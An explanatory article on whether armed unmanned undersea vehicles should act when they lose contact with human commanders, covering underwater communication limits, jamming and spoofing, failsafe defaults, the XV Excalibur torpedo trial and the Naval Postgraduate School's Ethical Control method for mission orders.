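# Should unmanned undersea vehicles act when they cannot reach human commanders?

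## What is the dilemma, and which vehicles could face it?

An unmanned undersea vehicle (UUV) is a submersible craft with no one aboard that follows its programming for most or all of a mission. News reports also call UUVs underwater drones or uncrewed submarines. They differ from the tethered robots of the offshore oil industry, whose pilots watch live video through a cable and can stop the machine at any moment. Navies have used small UUVs for decades to map the seabed and hunt for mines. Newer models are much larger and can stay at sea far longer, and some governments want them to carry torpedoes or mines.

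A UUV usually has no cable connecting it to its commanders. Seawater blocks most radio signals, and an enemy can also jam them, using deliberate noise or interference to keep a receiver from picking them up. Communications denial is any condition in which vehicle and commander cannot exchange trusted messages in time, whether because of jamming, physics, damage or a deliberate choice to stay silent.

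A vehicle that maps the seabed can lose contact for a day with little harm. But if a vehicle carries a weapon, its navy has to decide before it leaves port whether it should use force, do something milder, or do nothing when it detects what looks like a serious threat and cannot reach anyone. People make that choice in advance, even when they choose that the vehicle should do nothing. They make it through the mission order, which is the set of goals, limits, permissions and fallback actions that they load into the vehicle.

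### The strait

Suppose an armed UUV guards a strait during a crisis between two states, before any shooting has begun. Its sonar picks up a submerged contact, which its software classifies as a hostile submarine about to fire on a friendly ship with 300 people aboard. The vehicle reports the contact and requests orders but gets no answer. The software estimates that about ten minutes remain before the submarine fires.

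Software produced every part of that description except the silence. The contact may be a hostile submarine whose captain does not intend to fire, a neutral submarine, or a friendly one that strayed. The ten minutes are also a guess. The contact may also have a crew. A Russian-built Kilo-class submarine, a common diesel-electric type, carries about fifty people.

Speed and distance limit what the vehicle can do in the time. Large UUVs cruise at about three knots to save their batteries, and at that speed they cover less than a kilometre in ten minutes. A heavyweight torpedo running at 28 knots covers more than eight kilometres in the same time. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres a second, so an acoustic warning would reach a ship ten kilometres away in about seven seconds, but it would help only if the crew were listening and understood it. The vehicle has six options,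 some of which it can combine.

| Option | What the vehicle does | What it might gain | What it might cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Fires a torpedo at the contact | May stop the submarine before it shoots | Kills a crew on an unconfirmed classification, and may start the war |
| Warn | Sends a sonar pulse or coded sound to the ship, the submarine or both | The ship can turn and ready its decoys; the submarine's captain learns that someone is watching | Gives away the vehicle; the captain may take the pulse for the start of an attack |
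| Shadow | Follows the contact and records it | Preserves evidence and a track | Does little for the ship, and most submarines can outrun a UUV |
| Surface to call | Rises and tries radio or satellite | May put a human back in charge | Uses up minutes, may lose the contact, and may fail anyway |
| Withdraw | Leaves the area | Saves the vehicle and avoids an incident | Leaves the ship to its own defences |
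| Hold | Stays in place with the weapon locked and keeps listening | Keeps the other options open while time lasts | If the software was right, 300 people may die |

Withdrawing, surfacing and holding are also the usual candidates for a default on silence, which is what the vehicle does when it expects an answer and none comes. A navy can write any of them into a mission order in a line or two. But an order that permits attack has to spell out when it applies, and the software has to recognise those circumstances at sea. When a human gives permission in advance to use force under stated conditions, it is called delegated authority.

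### Four meanings of "acting"

People who argue over whether a UUV should act when it cannot reach its commanders sometimes mean different things by "act". The word can cover moving, reporting, using non-lethal measures, and killing, and someone may reasonably accept the first three but refuse the last.

A UUV routinely moves without human direction. It holds its depth, steers around obstacles and changes its route when a current pushes it off course, and it would be useless if it needed permission for these actions. Shadowing and withdrawing are mostly movement. They still need limits, because a UUV that follows a submarine into another state's territorial waters creates an incident even if it fires nothing, but a commander can usually recall it afterwards.

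A vehicle can report by surfacing to transmit, releasing a radio buoy, or sending sound to a relay. The main risk is to the vehicle, because a transmission may reveal its position to an enemy. In the strait that seems a minor drawback, although surfacing also takes the vehicle away from the contact for part of its ten minutes.

Non-lethal measures include warning pulses, decoys and noise that confuses an incoming torpedo. These don't kill anyone directly, but they can provoke the other side. A submarine captain who hears an unexplained sonar pulse at close range has to guess what comes next, under the same time pressure that the vehicle's designers imagined.

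The decision to kill differs from a UUV's other decisions because no later message can reverse it. A torpedo fired by mistake kills everyone in the submarine, whereas a mistaken report only wastes staff time. Most of the dispute over armed UUVs is about this decision alone, and readers can learn almost nothing about it from a claim that a vehicle "operates autonomously".

Navigating alone and choosing targets alone are separate capabilities. A UUV might cross an ocean without help and still keep its torpedo locked until a human sends a coded order. An old-fashioned sea mine cannot navigate, yet it explodes without a human order. US policy classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or specific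 target groups that an operator has selected. If an officer had selected this particular submarine before communications failed, the UUV would be semi-autonomous in carrying out the attack. In the running case, no officer has seen the submarine. The software detected it, identified it and assessed its intentions, so the UUV would be attacking as an autonomous weapon system.

Homing torpedoes are a slightly less clear case. After launch, a modern torpedo searches with its own sonar and steers itself towards what it finds, but on a crewed submarine the captain and crew have ordinarily chosen the target before firing.

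### Size, and what fits inside

The US Navy sorts UUVs by diameter. Small vehicles measure 3 to 10 inches across, medium ones 10 to 21, large ones 21 to 84, and extra-large ones more than 84 inches, or about 2.1 metres. Size matters to the dilemma because it limits which weapons a vehicle can carry. The American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo is 21 inches wide and nearly six metres long and weighs more than a tonne and a half. A small or medium UUV might deliver an explosive charge to something stationary, but it has no space for a weapon that can chase a submarine across a strait. In practice, the running case involves vehicles at the upper end of the scale, which the trade press calls XLUUVs.

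### The Excalibur firing

In September 2026, Britain and the United States put a Mk 48 torpedo into XV Excalibur, an experimental Royal Navy UUV that MSubs built in Plymouth. The vehicle is 12 metres long, about twice the length of the torpedo, and two metres across, and it displaces 19 tonnes. The Royal Navy calls it extra-large, though its width is close to the American boundary between large and extra-large.

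Allison (2026), in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*, draws on the US Navy's announcement to date the firing to 13 September and place it at the British Underwater Test and Evaluation Centre, a range on the north-west coast of Scotland. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), described it as a live firing and the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel. The firing was live in that a torpedo left the vehicle, but the US Navy called it an exercise torpedo, and Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, calls it inert.

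The engineers set out to prove that an American torpedo could be integrated with an allied vehicle. Officials told Naval Today, in *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026), that the event had validated the mechanical, electrical and software fit between the two. Roughly, this means that the hull could carry and release the torpedo, that power and data could pass between vehicle and weapon, and that their software worked together. According to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*, the team fitted Excalibur with a specialist management system to fire and control the torpedo, and the experiment took three weeks. Sources differ on which version of the torpedo the team used. Shephard gives the Mod 4; Rafidiarimanda, following the website Navy Lookout, gives the Mod 7, which has a newer sonar.

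The public statements say very little about who authorises release. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Chief of Naval Operations, spoke of combat power and interchangeability between the allies' platforms. The Prime Minister's Office, in announcing the firing, described the weapon, the vehicle and the benefit to NATO, but did not say who gave the order to fire or who would give it in future. The command on 13 September could have come from an officer at a console, from a timer, or from the vehicle's own software reaching a point in a script. Neither Allison nor Naval Today reports which. Naval Today reports that the next phase, Project CUTLASS, will use a different vehicle, the Dive-XL from the American company Anduril, and will take up "command and control architectures" and "tactical employment scenarios". That suggests the two navies largely postponed the question of who commands the weapon.

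The firing shows that a UUV can launch a heavyweight torpedo, but not that it can find a submarine, tell it from a friendly one and decide to attack it. Neither government has claimed otherwise. Those steps come before launch, and a team can test a launch thoroughly without attempting them.

Control was better documented in an earlier trial. In July 2025 the Royal Navy (2025) communicated with Excalibur while it was submerged in British waters and controlled it from a centre in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from its home port. Allied staff can evidently run the vehicle from that distance when the link works. But the trial was an exercise arranged among allies, so it offers little evidence about control in a strait where someone is trying to cut the link.

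### Other vehicles

Excalibur is still experimental, and no one has announced that it will patrol with live torpedoes. Other vehicles in discussions of armed UUVs range from weapons that have already exploded in a harbour to hulls whose contents outsiders can only guess at.

Ukraine has gone furthest in using these vehicles in war. Its security service announced in December 2025 that an underwater drone named Sub Sea Baby had struck a Kilo-class submarine in the Russian port of Novorossiysk. Russia denied any damage. Rafidiarimanda cites Sub Sea Baby to show that the Excalibur firing was a first for the allies but not for the world. Sub Sea Baby is certainly armed, since the vehicle itself is the explosive. But planners can choose a submarine tied up in port as a target days ahead, so the attack is a poor guide to the situation in the strait.

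Russia's Poseidon is also itself a weapon, a huge nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead. President Putin announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested one running on its reactor, though a propulsion test does not show that armed Poseidons are in service. Analysts generally expect it to travel to a target that humans set before launch, such as a coastal city, and its dangers have more to do with nuclear deterrence than with misjudging an unclear sonar contact.

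Boeing builds the US Navy's Orca, which is about 26 metres long with its payload section attached. The Navy plans to arm the Orca, which it wanted chiefly for laying mines. It took delivery of the first test vehicle in December 2023. If the Prime Minister's Office is right that the Excalibur firing was a first for both countries, no Orca had launched a torpedo by September 2026.

It is harder to tell whether China's vehicles could face the dilemma. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that China had brought out several oversized underwater vehicles during preparations for a military parade in Beijing, and that observers compared them with Poseidon. The comparison rests on appearance, and observers cannot tell from the hull alone what weapons a vehicle carries, if any, or how much freedom its software has to use them.

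Australia's Ghost Shark, an extra-large UUV from Anduril, is the most similar of these to the vehicle in the strait. Australia plans to spend up to A$1.7 billion on a fleet, according to Rafidiarimanda. Australian ministers have listed strike among its roles alongside surveillance, so it is intended for combat, but that does not establish that any Ghost Shark yet carries a weapon at sea. Weapons may follow fairly soon. Australia, Britain and the United States are jointly developing payloads for UUVs under their AUKUS security partnership. UKPOL's *AUKUS Partners Announce New Underwater Drone Project* lists strike and anti-submarine warfare among the possible uses, with the first capabilities due to enter service from 2027.

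## Why can an undersea vehicle lose contact with its commanders?

A submerged UUV often has no link to its commanders, or only a slow and patchy one, even in peacetime with nobody interfering. Aerial drones, by contrast, usually have a working radio link until something breaks it. Seawater absorbs most radio waves within metres. Sound carries much further underwater, but it travels slowly and carries little data. Most other methods involve getting an antenna into the air, on the vehicle or on something nearby.

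### Radio

Dissolved salt makes seawater a conductor of electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives small currents, the currents warm the water, and the wave loses that energy. Each further metre removes the same fraction of what remains. Physicists measure the loss by the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value:

δ = √(2/ωμσ)

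Here ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of the water (nearly that of empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and σ is the water's conductivity. *Electromagnetic Waves in Conductors*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Texas at Austin, derives the formula and applies it to submarines. A wave cannot get more than a few skin depths into the water, and the skin depth shrinks as the frequency rises.

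*Surface Electromagnetic Waves at Gradual Interfaces Between Lossy Media* (Smolyaninov, 2021) gives 4 siemens per metre as the usual assumption for seawater's conductivity. At that conductivity, the skin depth, the distance over which a wave's amplitude falls to about 37%, is about 1.8 metres at 20 kHz and 29 metres at 76 Hz. A vehicle 30 metres down would receive the 76 Hz wave at roughly a third of its surface amplitude, and the 20 kHz wave at about a twenty-millionth. Some military satellites work near 300 MHz, where the skin depth is about 1.5 centimetres.

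Navies broadcast to submarines at very low frequencies (VLF), between 3 and 30 kHz. According to the U.S. Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site Clam Lake, Wisconsin* (2001), these signals penetrate only tens of feet of water. The Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)* lists American transmitters of the 1990s with powers from 100 to 1,000 kilowatts, sending up to four channels at 50 bits per second each. A 400-character message, at eight bits a character, takes just over a minute on one channel. The stations send messages in order of priority, in a sequence that normally lasts two hours, so a routine order may also have to wait.

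Extremely low frequency (ELF) signals go deeper. Until 2004, the U.S. Navy ran two ELF sites that transmitted at 76 Hz and reached submarines hundreds of feet down almost anywhere in the world. The Wisconsin site alone had more than 28 miles of overhead antenna line, but the two sites together radiated only eight watts. They could send just a few characters a minute, so the Navy mostly used them to tell a submarine to come up and listen on a faster channel.

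A submarine cannot transmit on either band because the transmitter would be far too large to carry, and a UUV has even less room. A UUV at shallow depth could trail a wire antenna and receive a VLF message from shore recalling it, or permitting or forbidding an action. But it could not use VLF to report the contact in the strait, so the officer writing the broadcast might not know that a decision was needed.

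Researchers are looking for ways around the limit set by skin depth. Smolyaninov calculates that a 10 kHz wave could follow the boundary between water and a sandy seabed for about 500 metres, given a good receiver. Lew, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic Communication with an Acoustically Actuated Magnetoelectric Resonator and a Quantum Diamond Magnetometer*, built a very compact magnetic link at 20 kHz, but they tested it over 0.9 metres of air and calculated heavy losses beyond a metre in seawater. Such links might help a vehicle exchange data with a seabed station, but they would not reach a distant headquarters.

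### Sound

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so it takes 33 seconds to cover 50 kilometres. A question and its answer therefore take about 67 seconds to travel, plus the time modems and people need to process them. Radio in air would make the round trip in a third of a millisecond. The 67-second delay fits within the strait's ten minutes, but getting a message across 50 kilometres at all is a harder problem than the delay.

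An acoustic modem converts data into sound and back. Water absorbs high-frequency sound more quickly than low-frequency sound, but low frequencies carry less data per second, so designers trade range against data rate. The survey *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) reports ranges of tens or even hundreds of kilometres at 1 to 10 kHz, with data rates of tens to hundreds of bits per second. At 10 to 100 kHz, the range drops to a few kilometres and the rate rises to kilobits per second.

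Modems vary a good deal in speed and range. The field-tested one in *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) sends 1,000 bits per second and holds a stable link out to 5.5 kilometres. Another, in *The Design and Data Analysis of an Underwater Seismic Wave System*, reached 6,000 bits per second within 10 kilometres in sea trials. A third, in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026), sends 100 bits per second and needs about five seconds between transmissions. Large equipment can reach much farther. *Mean-Field-Type Game Theory with Rosenblatt Noise* (2025) describes a trial, reported in 2001, that sent data 3,250 kilometres from California to Hawaii at 37.5 bits per second, using a receiver that combined the signals from 20 hydrophones (underwater microphones).

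These rates limit what a commander could learn from the vehicle. At 1,000 bits per second, a 200-byte packet containing a position, a time, a classification and a confidence score takes about two seconds to send. Ten seconds of uncompressed audio, at 16 bits and 16,000 samples a second, would take about 43 minutes. Even compressed tenfold, the recording would take nearly half of the ten minutes. An officer who got the vehicle's message in time would probably have to judge the contact from the software's summary, without hearing the recording.

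Advertised ranges are also a poor guide to how many messages arrive. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports tests off La Spezia in November 2025, supported by the Italian Navy. In each run, one small vehicle sent 100 packets of 64 bytes to another. At 120 metres 98 arrived, and at 265 metres 78. At about a kilometre, 15 arrived in one run and 9 in another. The delay at that distance was about 1.5 seconds, more than twice the time sound needed to travel it.

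The team then moved the vehicles to the depth where sound travelled slowest, because such a layer tends to trap sound and carry it further. At about a kilometre, the number of packets received rose from 15 to 17 and from 9 to 15. At the two shorter distances it fell, from 98 to 59 and from 78 to 35. Cosimo and colleagues call the short-range differences negligible, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. When they simulated the conditions recorded during the trial, changing depth cut losses at 1,000 metres by more than 95%, far more than in the real trial. Nobody controlled which way the vehicles pointed, and the signal was strongest when they lay stern to stern, which may explain part of the mismatch. A military modem with more power could do much better, but the trial is a reason not to trust simulated results for a link.

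Suppose the vehicle in the strait had a link as poor as the worst of these, with 9% of packets arriving, and repeated its report every five seconds. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, it would need 32 attempts, or almost three minutes, for a 95% chance of getting one through. The reply would take just as long. If headquarters were 50 kilometres away, the sound's travel time in both directions would add 67 seconds, leaving an officer about three and a half minutes to read the report and decide. The real wait could be much longer, because losses tend to come in runs: whatever spoils one packet often spoils the next.

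Much of the trouble comes from echoes. *Wideband Ultrasonic Acoustic Underwater Channels* (2024) identifies three main paths that sound takes to a receiver in shallow water off Cartagena. It travels directly, bounces off the surface or bounces off the seabed, an effect engineers call multipath. The echoes arrive late and overlap with later parts of the signal. In the harbour and sea recordings used for *E2E-WAVE* (2026), a project to send video through water, echoes kept arriving for 100 to 130 milliseconds. A modem that sends 1,000 single bits a second spends one millisecond on each, so an echo could overlap with a bit sent 100 bits later. Modems can correct for this by spreading data over many tones or by estimating the echoes and removing them, but the echo pattern keeps changing as the waves and the vehicle move.

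Background noise shortens the range further. *A Modular Smart Ocean Observatory for Development of Sensors, Underwater Communication and Surveillance of Environmental Parameters* includes measurements from a fish-cage platform at Austevoll in Norway. A research project's echo sounders produced strong bursts between 35 and 55 kHz, within the band that many modems use. At other times the noise rose at every frequency, possibly because of pumps supplying a facility on land.

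### Light, relays and surfacing

Optical links use light, usually blue or green, and can carry far more data than sound. Cosimo and colleagues note that they work only over short ranges, and that cloudy water, outside light and poor alignment all degrade them. A vehicle would have to travel to within tens of metres of its partner. This suits a vehicle unloading survey data at a docking station, but not one that has to stay near a submarine.

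A relay at the surface can pick up sound underwater and transmit through the air. Zou and Sun (2025), in *An Acoustic Underwater Glider for the Real-Time Transmission of Observation Data*, tested such a relay in the South China Sea. A control centre ashore sent requests by satellite to a wave-powered craft on the surface, which passed them on by sound to an underwater glider, a UUV that moves by changing its buoyancy. The glider's replies came back the same way, from as far as 5.1 kilometres. The Royal Navy presumably used something similar to control Excalibur from Australia in 2025, since no direct link could carry detailed commands that far through water.

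A relay already in place delays a message by only seconds. But it has to stay within a few kilometres of the vehicle, so an enemy who spots it knows roughly where to search, and one who sinks or jams it cuts off every vehicle that depends on it. More relays would help, and the US Navy plans to add routing to its existing acoustic equipment so that messages can pass through several nodes, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy to develop an undersea networking capability to support UUV operations*. Vehicles can also move to find a better connection. Cosimo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in Norwegian waters in which vehicles detected that they had lost the link and moved until they restored it.

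A vehicle without a relay can release a buoy to transmit its message. In *Unmanned, Unseen & Under the Sea*, written around 2011, Johnston and Richardson, both then serving US submarine officers, recommend expendable buoys for most transmissions by submarines and UUVs operating close to an enemy. If the buoy waits before transmitting, the vehicle has time to move away from the spot the signal will reveal. However, even in ten minutes, a vehicle at cruising speed would not get far, and in the strait that wait would use up all the available time.

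The vehicle can surface to make its own radio or satellite connection. Climbing from 100 metres at three knots and an angle of 30 degrees, it would reach the surface in a little over two minutes. It would then have to find a satellite, send its report and wait for a human to answer while exposed to radar, cameras and anyone listening for radio signals. Deep gliders take much longer to surface. The one that Zou and Sun tested dived to 850 metres and moved at about one knot, so even a vertical climb at that speed would take 27 minutes.

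Researchers and navies have mostly responded by calling for vehicles that can operate on their own. Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* that a submerged UUV must plan its route and control its movement on board because acoustic links are slow and unreliable. Inside Defense reported that the US Navy, responding to a 2012 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, said undersea systems must work with less supervision than those in the air, on land or on the surface.

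For weapons, however, Johnston and Richardson expected that for the foreseeable future unmanned systems would fire only when a human had specifically directed it and had some way to check the target. An armed UUV would therefore need a better connection than an unarmed one. It would also operate close to an enemy, where a good connection is hardest to keep and most likely to reveal the vehicle.

### Five causes of silence

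The vehicle in the strait has sent its report and received no reply. An enemy may be jamming the channel, or the signal may have faded naturally. Equipment may have broken on the vehicle or elsewhere. The commanders may have chosen not to transmit, or they may be dead or busy. The vehicle has some evidence about the cause, but each clue fits more than one.

| Cause | Clue available to the vehicle | What else could produce the same clue |
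|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Strong, persistent noise on the channel it uses | Echo sounders, pumps, passing ships |
| Natural fading | Weak or garbled signals against ordinary background noise | A failing receiver, or a fault at the relay |
| Damage | A failed self-test, or no trace of its own test sounds | A fault in the test equipment; a clean result also leaves the relay and shore station unchecked |
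| Chosen silence | A period of silence written into the mission order | A real failure during the same period |
| Commanders dead or busy | Routine broadcasts stop, or continue with no reply to the request | A broken transmitter, or a request that never arrived |

Signals often fade from natural causes. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, some submariners regard low-frequency radio as "akin to black magic" because it seems to work or fail at random. Submarines also commonly stay silent by choice. Johnston and Richardson wanted them to acknowledge messages only when there was a military need, since any transmission can reveal the sender.

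Acknowledgements would help a little. Zou and Sun's modem sends one packet, waits for an acknowledgement and sends the packet again if the acknowledgement is missing or garbled. But a missing acknowledgement could mean either that the packet never arrived or that the acknowledgement was lost on the way back. In the strait, a commander may have read the report and answered "do not fire" several times without the vehicle receiving any of the answers.

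The vehicle could combine clues to infer why it lost contact. If the routine VLF broadcast arrives on schedule, the vehicle's radio receiver works and somebody or something ashore is still transmitting, so it is less likely that headquarters has been destroyed. But the broadcast doesn't show whether the acoustic link that was supposed to carry the vehicle's request is working. Software can narrow the possible causes and roughly estimate their odds, but it could rarely settle on one.

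The likelihood of each cause matters because the causes call for different responses. A destroyed headquarters suggests that a war has begun, while fading is not evidence of enemy action. Suppose, with invented figures, that fading and faults silence the link on one day in ten, and an attack destroys the headquarters on one day in ten thousand. Only about one silent day in a thousand would then mean a destroyed headquarters. A crisis or evidence of jamming would raise that proportion, but jamming does not prove an attack. States interfere with signals in peacetime, and an exercise or a badly adjusted transmitter can do it by accident.

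Spoofing, the sending of false signals that pass for genuine ones, can be worse than silence. A vehicle that receives no message follows the default its own navy chose, but one that accepts a forged order does what the forger wants, which might be to surface, go home or fire on a neutral ship, and it has no reason to keep asking for instructions. Navies therefore authenticate orders with codes. Researchers have also tried to detect forgeries from the sound of the signal. *Cooperative Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2018) describes two sea experiments in Israel that compared features such as echo spread and received power, which differ when a signal comes from a different place. The method might expose a forger in the wrong position, but those features also change as the sender, the receiver and the water move, so it could not be the only check on a lethal order.

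### Jamming over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence of what armed forces do when they keep losing contact with their weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones need a continuous link to an operator, and they typically crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it.

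Both armies have responded partly by automating more of the drone's work. Commonly, a pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on a screen, and software then steers the drone through the last stretch, where the link is most likely to fail. Because a human has selected the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous in American terms. By 2026, according to CSIS, automatic target recognition and navigation aids were routine in Ukraine. A typical strike by a single small drone still involved three to six people, including a commander who decided whether to attack.

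It is less clear how many drones choose their own targets. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded an aerial drone that handles a whole mission alone, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements might be true if the V2U can find and attack targets but still needs people for other parts of its mission. Otherwise they conflict, and they are weak evidence that drones now commonly attack targets that no human chose. Besides using autonomy, both sides counter jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, much as navies have long steered torpedoes by wire.

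In Ukraine, the loss of drone links has pressured armies to put targeting on board, and they have done so step by step. The last step is harder at sea. An aerial drone usually has a link for most of its flight, and its pilot has seen the target through its camera minutes or seconds before contact fails. A UUV may have been out of contact for days when it first detects a submarine, and it relies on sonar data alone, which Vishwakarma and colleagues describe as sparse and noisy. Ukrainian and Russian units also use huge numbers of drones and can learn from the ones that miss. No navy has comparable experience with UUVs that hunt submarines.

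The political setting also differs. Russia and Ukraine are already at war, and along much of the front a vehicle on the far side of the line is very probably hostile. In the strait, fighting has not begun, and neutral and friendly submarines may be passing through.

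## What can a vehicle be told to do when contact is lost?

A UUV that has lost contact can follow only the instructions it already carries. For unarmed vehicles these are often just a timer and a fallback action. An armed vehicle also needs limits on when, where and against what it may use its weapon, and a way to tell genuine orders from forged ones. The fullest public attempt to provide these comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School.

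### From loading to lost contact

Before departure, staff load the mission order, charts, cryptographic keys, a library of sounds for identifying contacts, and a timetable for listening and reporting. At sea, the software monitors a few readings, including the time since the last valid message, battery charge, likely position error, and equipment self-test results. When a reading crosses the limit set in the mission order, the software switches to the fallback action for that problem.

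A vehicle can be programmed to respond when it receives no signal from its operator for a set time. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot that runs on small underwater robots, describes a limit of only five seconds. The operator's station sends a regular signal called a heartbeat. If none arrives within that time, the software follows the owner's earlier choice to do nothing, send a warning, hold depth, surface, or disarm, which stops the motors.

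A five-second timeout suits a robot on a cable, but over an acoustic link it would cause constant false alarms. Suppose a station sent one heartbeat a second and only 15% arrived, as in one of the runs off La Spezia. If losses were independent, the chance of losing a given five heartbeats in a row would be 44%.

Vehicles that work far from their operators therefore wait longer. *NeedComms*, a script from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, sends a vehicle back towards the surface an hour after it last surfaced. The vehicle then tries to communicate for up to 30 minutes before it gives up, takes another GPS fix and dives again. Including the time allowed for the climb and first GPS fix, a failed attempt can take just over an hour. An example mission in Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012) makes a glider abort if nothing resets its watchdog timer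 for 13.5 hours. None of these settings would help in the strait, where the whole emergency lasts ten minutes.

Programmers also have to define "last contact". The MBARI script counts from the last GPS fix, because the vehicle does not register a communication until it has cleared its whole queue of messages. If the script counted from the last communication, a vehicle that dived with messages still waiting could turn straight back to the surface. Fallbacks can also come in stages. In another MBARI mission, the vehicle homes in on an underwater dock and surfaces only after its attempts fail.

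Two details of the ArduPilot design would matter more on an armed vehicle. The failsafe stays inactive until a station first connects, so it would never trigger on a vehicle that left port with a dead modem. When contact returns, the vehicle stays in its fallback mode until someone changes the mode. That second rule would also suit a weapon, because a brief return of signal is weak evidence that a commander is back in control.

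### Choosing a default

In the table below, "disarm" means locking the weapon, not stopping the motors.

| Default on silence | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The patrol, through routine fading and faults | The chance to correct an order that events have overtaken |
| Loiter | A known position where commanders can look for the vehicle | Battery charge, and some concealment if an enemy is searching the area |
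| Withdraw | The vehicle, its codes and the peace | The patrol, which an enemy could then end by jamming |
| Surface and call | The chance of a human decision | Concealment, time and perhaps the contact |
| Disarm | Anyone the vehicle might attack by mistake | Every use of the weapon, including those its commanders would have approved |
| Engage only pre-selected targets | A human's choice of target | Any response to a threat that no officer has seen |
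| Engage anything matching a class | The ability to attack a new threat | Human judgement about the individual target |

Continuing, loitering, withdrawing and surfacing concern where the vehicle goes, while the other three defaults concern its weapon. A mission order can set movement and weapon defaults separately. For example, a vehicle might continue its patrol for a day with the torpedo locked, then surface, then go home.

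In the strait, a rule limited to pre-selected targets would have the same result as disarming the vehicle, because no officer has selected the submarine. A rule based on class would let the vehicle fire, but any misclassification could then be lethal, and sonar classification is far from reliable.

### The Ethical Control project

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) sets out a method for writing and checking mission orders for vehicles that may use force. Raytheon Missiles & Defense, a weapons manufacturer, funded the study and employed Wu. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's summary, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the project aims to make commanders confident that vehicles will do what they are told and nothing they are forbidden to do.

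The method came from work on the school's own vehicles. In the 1990s, its researchers ran a small UUV called Phoenix with software meant to replace a submarine commander's reasoning. Phoenix worked well at sea, but they realised that they could not, in general, prove that such software would carry out a given mission correctly. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they used a finite set of steps with fixed transitions and checked every possible outcome.

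*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) gives a sample order with five goals. The vehicle searches area A, takes an environmental sample there, searches area B, makes a rendezvous in area C and travels to its recovery point. For each goal, the order specifies the next step after success and after failure. If the search of area A fails, the vehicle skips the sample and goes to area B. If the sampling fails, it goes straight to the recovery point. These branches allow only 18 sequences of success and failure, so an officer could read every one before launch.

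The Ethical Control project added a third outcome, the exception, alongside success and failure. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) write that an exception can mean that conditions have made it unethical to finish the current phase, that the time limit has passed, or that the vehicle cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Without this outcome, a programmer would have to treat "cannot tell" as a success or a failure, which could be disastrous if the goal were to confirm that a contact is hostile.

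While the vehicle pursues a goal, it must obey constraints, which include forbidden zones, time limits and a requirement for human permission. Brutzman and colleagues let humans give that permission either in real time or in advance, by storing the authorisation in the vehicle's memory. Their method can express an order that forbids firing without a live message or one that delegates authority to fire, so it does not by itself determine whether a vehicle may fire while out of contact.

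The researchers write orders in a structured language that both officers and software can read. They then translate each order into an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms relate. One rule is that a mission must start with exactly one goal, so an order with two starting goals would fail a check against the rules. Officers can also query the translated order, for instance to confirm that it contains the limits their rules of engagement require.

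Brutzman marks two important rules as impossible to express in the ontology's logic: that a vehicle must be able to recognise every constraint on its mission, and that it must be able to achieve every goal. People or other software therefore have to check, for example, that a vehicle forbidden to attack neutral submarines can identify one. The vocabulary also has an important gap, because it defines "attack" as using firepower and manoeuvre to destroy an enemy but leaves open how the vehicle establishes who the enemy is.

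### The four missions

Brutzman and colleagues developed four increasingly difficult missions as unclassified stand-ins for classified ones. In the first, an unmanned aircraft or boat follows a sailor who has fallen overboard, close enough to the ship for the crew to take direct control. In the second, a vehicle goes over the horizon to track a lifeboat. Contact may be lost, so its orders must include default behaviour. In the third, a vehicle defends a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. It can issue warnings and then attack, but only after a human has confirmed who the pirates are and ordered lethal force.

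In the fourth mission, an adversary arranges for a hospital ship to emit a warship's electronic signals, and the researchers compare two orders. Under the first, the vehicles react to the signals at once and attack the ship, which would be a war crime. Under the second, they must check the contact's identity and obtain human permission before attacking. The permission does not come, so they hold fire, report the threat and start searching for whoever is behind the deception.

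The simulations mostly tested the logic of the orders. The team ran the sailor mission interactively, with an operator entering the outcome of each phase and the program choosing the next one. They also laid out all four missions in AUV Workbench, a physics-based simulator. But their future work includes displaying the missions as they run and automating tests of every possible sequence, and they write that all the missions still need demonstrations of the full method. They report no rates of misidentification, lost messages or wrongful attacks.

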